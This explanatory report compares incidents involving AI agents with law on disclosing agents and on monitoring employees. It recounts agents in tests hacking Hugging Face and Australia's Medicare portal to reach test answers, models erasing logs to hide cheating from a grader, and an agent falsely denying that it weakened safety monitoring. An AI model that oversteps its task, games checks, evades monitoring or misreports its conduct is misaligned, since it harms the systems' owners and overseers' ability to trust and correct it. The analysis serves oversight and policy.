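OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials. The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a non-public file can hold program settings instead of personal data. The full extent of the breach was still uncertain when the government announced it in late September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack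 of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

### Who noticed, and who could say whose agent it was

| | Hugging Face | AISI | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm that exposed the incident | Combined security warnings at Hugging Face | Tor traffic at AISI | None in Australia; OpenAI's review of old runs |
| Evidence of an agent | Pattern of actions, then the agent's logs | AISI's records of its own test | OpenAI's records |
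| How the operator became known | OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence | AISI was the operator | OpenAI emailed the agency |
| Time from the first known action until the operator discovered it | 11 days | 3 days | Up to 54 days |

The alarms at Hugging Face and AISI came from ordinary security monitoring. None of the three accounts credits a behavioral fingerprint, a text detector or a hidden instruction with exposing an agent, and CAPTCHAs did not stop the agent that met them in AISI's test. The incidents therefore don't show how well these methods work, but they suggest that a company without an agent detector may still catch an agent that behaves like an intruder.

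Agent IDs would not have helped the targets much either. The agents at Hugging Face used other people's tokens, the one on GitHub invented identities, and the one in Australia used no account at all.

The maintainer kept malicious code out of a public project by refusing to approve it, even though several accounts were urging approval. At OpenAI, however, the on-call staff saw a real warning on June 27 and let the test continue. The test involved hacking, so they already had an explanation for the activity, which probably made the alert seem less serious than it was.

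Each time, identifying the operator required the operator's own records. Those records also contained the agent's instructions, which outsiders could not see. The intrusion looked to Hugging Face like the work of an attacker who had deliberately targeted it. OpenAI's records showed that the agents had instead been assigned a cybersecurity test and had gone looking for the answers. Without those records, Hugging Face might have learned which model was involved but not whether anyone had ordered the attack.

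Outside checks matter because an operator has an interest in how others understand such an incident. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings and gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to independently assess the models' behavior. Hugging Face's evidence was a further check, because the company had collected much of it before knowing that OpenAI was involved.

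An agent's statements about its own conduct are weak evidence. ABC News reported in October that an OpenAI agent had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). Some of the models in the Hugging Face incident had also tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from an automated grader. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

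### Why quiet office use is different

All three cases were severe, were discovered, and began in testing or internal research, so they can't show how often agents do such things or what share of incidents goes unnoticed. The Medicare breach would probably have remained unknown if OpenAI had not reviewed its old runs. Incidents would be missing from this comparison if the operator kept no records or chose not to report what it found.

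The operators were also unusually well equipped to investigate. OpenAI and AISI had detailed records of what each agent had done, and AISI knew exactly which runs to examine. An employee who runs a homemade agent on a laptop may have no records. If the employee wants to hide the agent, the company can't expect the kind of help Hugging Face received from OpenAI.

The biggest difference is whether the activity itself would raise an alarm. Scanning a network or sending data through Tor is unusual on most business systems, whoever does it. But an agent that approves an invoice in an employee's open session is using the right account to do something the account permits, so there would be no reason for security software that looks for intruders to flag it.

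## Duties to disclose agents and limits on monitoring staff

When an agent works in an employee's open session, the company will learn about it only if someone discloses it or the company monitors its staff more closely. Few laws require anyone to disclose an agent in a company's internal systems, while several restrict how an employer may monitor the people who use those systems. Whether an employee has to report an agent that approved an invoice, for example, therefore depends mostly on company policy.

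### Who must disclose an agent, and to whom

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems meant to interact directly with people. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people are told, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. This duty does not apply where that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person.

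The article doesn't distinguish between customers and colleagues, so a support agent that chats with both would have to identify itself to both. A company that builds such an agent and uses it under its own name counts as the provider. The article fits less well when an employee has told a purchased agent to answer email in the employee's name, because the duty falls on the agent's provider and Article 50(1) doesn't require the employee to tell anyone. The invoice approval probably falls outside the article, because the agent was interacting with a finance system, not a person.

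Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can read. Organizations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and some text published to inform the public. These duties wouldn't show whether a person or an agent sent an email, since a person can send text that a model wrote.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 50 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to meet the marking requirement. The proposal did not change the start date of the duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI.

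California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear disclosure avoids liability. The law applies to public-facing websites and applications, so it doesn't cover a company's internal finance system. It defines a bot as an account whose actions are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, so an employee's account that an agent uses for ten minutes a day might not qualify.

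California's later law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a notice when a reasonable user might think the chatbot is human, but excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations or internal research. AB 410, a broader bill introduced in 2025, proposed requiring bots to identify themselves at first contact, regardless of the intent of the people deploying them.

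Incident reporting duties apply only after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An undisclosed agent could cause such a breach by sending customers' bank details to an unapproved AI provider. The duty would arise from the breach itself, whether an agent or an employee had sent the data. The AI Act's rules on serious incidents apply to providers of high-risk systems, and an ordinary invoice agent would usually not be a high-risk system.

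| Rule | Colleague | Customer | Internal finance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Covered if the agent is meant to interact with people | Covered on the same terms | Not covered |
| California bot law | Generally not covered | Covered against deception in online sales | Not covered |
| California companion chatbot law | Not covered | Customer service bots excluded | Not covered |
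| GDPR breach notification | Told if their own data is at high risk | Told if their own data is at high risk | Regulator told of a reportable breach |

A company can fill the gap with a policy, much as open-source projects have done for contributors. A useful policy would specify where the disclosure has to appear. An agent ID in the finance log helps an auditor, but suppliers can't see that log, so if the company wants them to know, it has to include a notice in the agent's emails.

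### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Website owners also use contracts to require disclosure. Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves in its store. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional Assistant that can shop there for a user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant.

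| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Amazon blocks Comet's agent, and a new version gets past the block within 24 hours |
| November 2025 | Amazon sues Perplexity |
| March 9, 2026 | A district court temporarily bars the agent from Amazon's store |
| March 17, 2026 | An appeals court pauses that order |
| August 4, 2026 | The appeals court cancels the order |
| September 10, 2026 | The appeals court leaves its ruling in place after Amazon asks it to reconsider |
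| September 21, 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint |

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), accuses Perplexity of disguising its Comet agent as Google's Chrome browser. Kaba argues that a store has to recognize agents to monitor them and restrict harmful ones. Kaba also says that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Kaba cites reports that attackers could manipulate Comet through prompt injection, and complains of the cost of tracing the agent and blocking it again after each change.

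In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison leaves out Amazon's commercial interest. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that fewer people see the products when agents do the shopping.

Perplexity replied that only its users accessed Amazon's servers, and it accused Amazon of using legal threats to block innovation. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does much more than display a page and fill in a form, and that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as working like an efficient human shopper. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity also argued on appeal that the district court had merged separate legal tests into one and should have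 made Amazon post a bond.

The appeals court decided a narrower question. The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The court held that "whoever" refers to a person and that the Assistant is a tool, so it had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was gaining access.

The answer depended on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court concluded that the user was the one accessing the store. It reached the same result under California's computer crime law.

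The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users of AI browsers to criminal liability. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court warned in its opinion that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

None of this gives agents a general right to stay anonymous. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The ruling concerned a temporary order and one product's design. The result could differ for an agent that runs on its maker's servers and contacts a store from there. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

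Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon's amended complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Proof that those servers contacted Amazon directly would matter because the ruling relied on there being no such contact.

Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September, objecting that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and seemed to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse can use a password from secure storage without seeing it. A few weeks after the block, Meta began cryptographically signing some of Muse's requests, which addresses the first objection but doesn't oblige Amazon to allow Muse.

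The shift to contract law could make users responsible for undisclosed agents. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Similarly, an employee who sends a browser agent to a supplier's website might break terms the employer has accepted, even if the employer didn't know about the agent.

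### What detection collects about employees

A detector that looks for agents in browser sessions records mostly people, because people run most of the sessions. The script that Kang and colleagues put on their test pages recorded each visitor's mouse position as often as every 16 milliseconds. At that rate, ten minutes of continuous movement would produce about 37,500 positions. An employee who has to use the finance system has less choice about being recorded this way than a volunteer in a study.

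Such data can also identify the person. Crichton and co-authors analyzed the browsing behavior of 150,000 users over two years and found, according to Kang and colleagues, that a user loses 78–85% of their anonymity within 60 seconds of starting a new browsing session. The browsing patterns changed only over months. Combining them with browser fingerprints identified users among 100,000 people with an F1 score of 0.869.

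Kang and colleagues don't specify how they measure anonymity, and the practical meaning of the 78–85% figure depends on that measure. Privacy researchers often count in bits, where each bit halves the number of people a user might be. It takes about 17.2 bits to single out one person among 150,000, so losing 78–85% of those bits would leave between 6 and 14 people. If the percentage instead meant the share of people ruled out, between 22,500 and 33,000 would remain.

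The finance system already identifies employees when they sign in, so the immediate loss of anonymity there is small. The greater danger is that someone could use the stored pattern elsewhere, for example to work out who filled in an anonymous staff survey or contacted a whistleblowing site. Because the finance system's records cover only one application, they may identify people less well than records of general browsing. But they can still show when an employee takes breaks, how fast they work, and perhaps that an injury has changed the way they type.

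### When an employer may monitor

The GDPR requires employers to have a legal basis for collecting personal data when they monitor staff. Consent is usually a poor basis at work, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. Employers more often rely on legitimate interests, which requires them to show that the monitoring has a proper purpose, is necessary for that purpose, and doesn't override the employee's rights.

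Preventing false invoices is a proper purpose for monitoring, but it is harder to show that the monitoring is necessary. If the company could protect large payments by asking for a confirmation on the employee's phone, it would struggle to justify recording everyone's typing all day. Proportionality also affects how much the company can monitor. Examining the approval of a suspicious $50,000 payment is easier to defend than scoring every page that every employee opens. The company must tell employees what data it collects, why, who receives the data and how long it keeps them.

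Under EU regulators' guidelines, a company that systematically monitors employees' workstations and internet activity is likely to need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks that it must complete before monitoring starts. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the UK regulator expects employers to tell staff about the nature, extent and reasons for monitoring, and accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances.

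The purpose of a detector can change which rules apply. The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify a particular person, and its definition of biometric data includes behavioral characteristics. A company that uses typing rhythm only to separate agents from people can reasonably argue that this protection doesn't apply. The argument fails if the company also uses typing rhythm to check whether the person typing is a particular employee.

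In 2015, a German employer told its staff that it would log their internet traffic and use of its systems, then installed a program that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. Based on the records, it dismissed a web developer for doing private work, some of which the developer admitted. In July 2017, Germany's Federal Labor Court ruled the dismissal invalid. The employer could not use the keystroke records because it had no concrete suspicion of a crime or other serious breach when it collected them.

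Timing data without the typed text is less intrusive than a full keystroke record, so the case doesn't settle whether an employer may use a behavioral detector. But it suggests that telling staff about the monitoring is not enough. A company that collects behavioral data about everyone and then looks for suspects risks being unable to use the evidence and losing in court.

Unreliable measurements are also hard to justify as necessary. In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a real estate company €40,000 for excessive monitoring of its staff. The company's software had counted several minutes without keyboard or mouse activity as time not worked, although an employee might have been in a meeting or on the phone. An employer that treats a jumping pointer as proof of an AI agent would be open to the same criticism, because people who use touchscreens or assistive tools can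 also make the pointer jump.

In some countries, the employer also needs the agreement of employees' representatives. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives a works council, which staff elect to represent them, a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. Courts have applied this even when the employer has another purpose for the technology. If the employer and the council can't agree on a detector, a conciliation committee decides.

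Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive also generally requires a user's consent before anyone stores or reads information on their device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. EU regulators' guidelines apply the rule to scripts that make a browser send back information about the device. A shop that collects fonts and screen sizes to detect agents must therefore consider this rule as well as the GDPR. An employer isn't automatically exempt when it owns the laptop, because the rule also protects the person using it.

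A detector might count as high-risk under the AI Act, which classifies systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior as high-risk. This is more likely if managers use its scores in discipline than if the scores only trigger a payment check. Employers that use a high-risk system must inform the affected workers and their representatives. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for such systems to as late as December 2027.

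US law generally gives employers more freedom, though the rules vary by state. New York requires private employers that monitor employees' email, phone or internet use to give new staff written notice, obtain their acknowledgment and post the notice where employees can see it. Civil penalties start at $500 for a first violation. The law doesn't require employers to show that the monitoring is necessary. An employer in New York might therefore need little more than a notice to deploy a detector that would require months of analysis and negotiation in Germany.

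### Less intrusive ways to detect agents

The least intrusive check examines the agent's credential instead of the employee's behavior. The finance system can verify a token or cryptographic signature without recording anyone's mouse movements. This check misses agents that present no credential, including any that act through an employee's open session.

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reports that OpenAI's software stopped visiting a test site when the site's rules refused it, and that Cloudflare saw no further attempts under another name. Perplexity used crawlers that did not identify themselves, but Cloudflare reports that its bot detection recognized all of their activity. Cloudflare sells that detection, and an agent in an employee's own browser is harder to recognize than a crawler.

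A company that still wants behavioral evidence could process it on the employee's laptop. A browser extension would analyze typing and pointer movement and send the finance system only a score for each approval. The company would not hold a detailed record of how each person works, but it couldn't recheck an old approval with a better detector. An employee who controls the laptop might alter the extension to report a low score. Sending only a score is also less fair to employees, because someone accused on the basis of a score may need the underlying data to challenge it. The laptop could keep that data for a few days and let the employee decide whether to release it. The ePrivacy rule may still apply, since the score comes from information on the device.

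Deleting data quickly limits what a thief or a curious manager can learn, but also what an investigator can recover. OpenAI found the breach of Australia's Medicare portal almost two months after it happened, so behavioral data kept for seven days would already have been deleted. A company can keep different records for different periods. Token numbers and request numbers reveal little about how a person works and are among the best evidence of an agent's actions, so they are worth keeping longer than pointer movements.

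A company could estimate how common agents are by counting the likely agent sessions in each department, without storing any employee's result. It could not use these counts to investigate a particular approval. Counts for small groups can also expose individuals. If a team has 12 agent users one month and 11 after one person leaves, colleagues can guess that the person who left used an agent.

Surveys can protect individual answers by making some of them random. Suppose 400 employees each flip a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails say truthfully whether they have used an undisclosed agent. If 240 people answer "yes", about 200 of them did so because the coin came up heads. The other 40 were among the roughly 200 who answered truthfully, which suggests that 20% of staff have used one. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or from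 using an agent. The estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for honest answers to a direct question.

Chan and colleagues distinguish linking an agent to a legal identity from making that identity public. They compare the link to a car's license plate, which is tied to a driver through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity of an agent's user and release it only to authorized parties, for example when someone takes legal action. Alternatively, a credential could show that a real person is responsible for the agent without naming that person.

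This would suit a website operator that wants someone to be accountable for an agent but doesn't need to know who. The operator can't investigate on its own, because it depends on the intermediary for answers. Such a credential is less useful in a finance system, where the company has to know whether the same person requested and approved a payment. The company could keep the names internal and show suppliers only that an authorized person was responsible.

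### Weighing false accusations against misled colleagues

Continuous monitoring repeatedly exposes honest employees to the risk of a false flag. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest employees each week, and its errors are independent from week to week, about 41% of them will be flagged at least once within a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who use dictation software or a screen reader. Fewer employees would then be falsely flagged, but some would have to explain themselves again and again, and an appeal that corrects the record would not make up for that.

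Agent IDs spare employees this kind of monitoring, but they also let websites refuse agents for reasons unrelated to security. In its brief in the Perplexity case, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that journalists and researchers also use automated tools to study online platforms, often through volunteers' accounts. A platform that could recognize all such tools could shut out people investigating it. This is another reason not to require IDs on every public website, but it hardly applies to a company's own finance system.

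A focus on the employee's privacy can obscure the interests of people who deal with an undisclosed agent. A clerk may pass an unusual invoice because they believe the approver will read it. A customer may reveal a medical problem to explain a late payment, thinking only a sympathetic person will see the message. Neither can judge how much to rely on the exchange, or what to disclose, without knowing that an agent is involved.

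A company can protect both of them without measuring anyone's typing. It can require a notice on messages that an agent sends and a visible mark on approvals that an agent makes. The notice doesn't have to name the employee to outsiders, as long as the company's records do. Some employees will leave the notice off, particularly if they expect disclosure to bring extra scrutiny or a reprimand. A company that punishes people for admitting they used an agent will learn less from its disclosure policy and have to rely more on monitoring.
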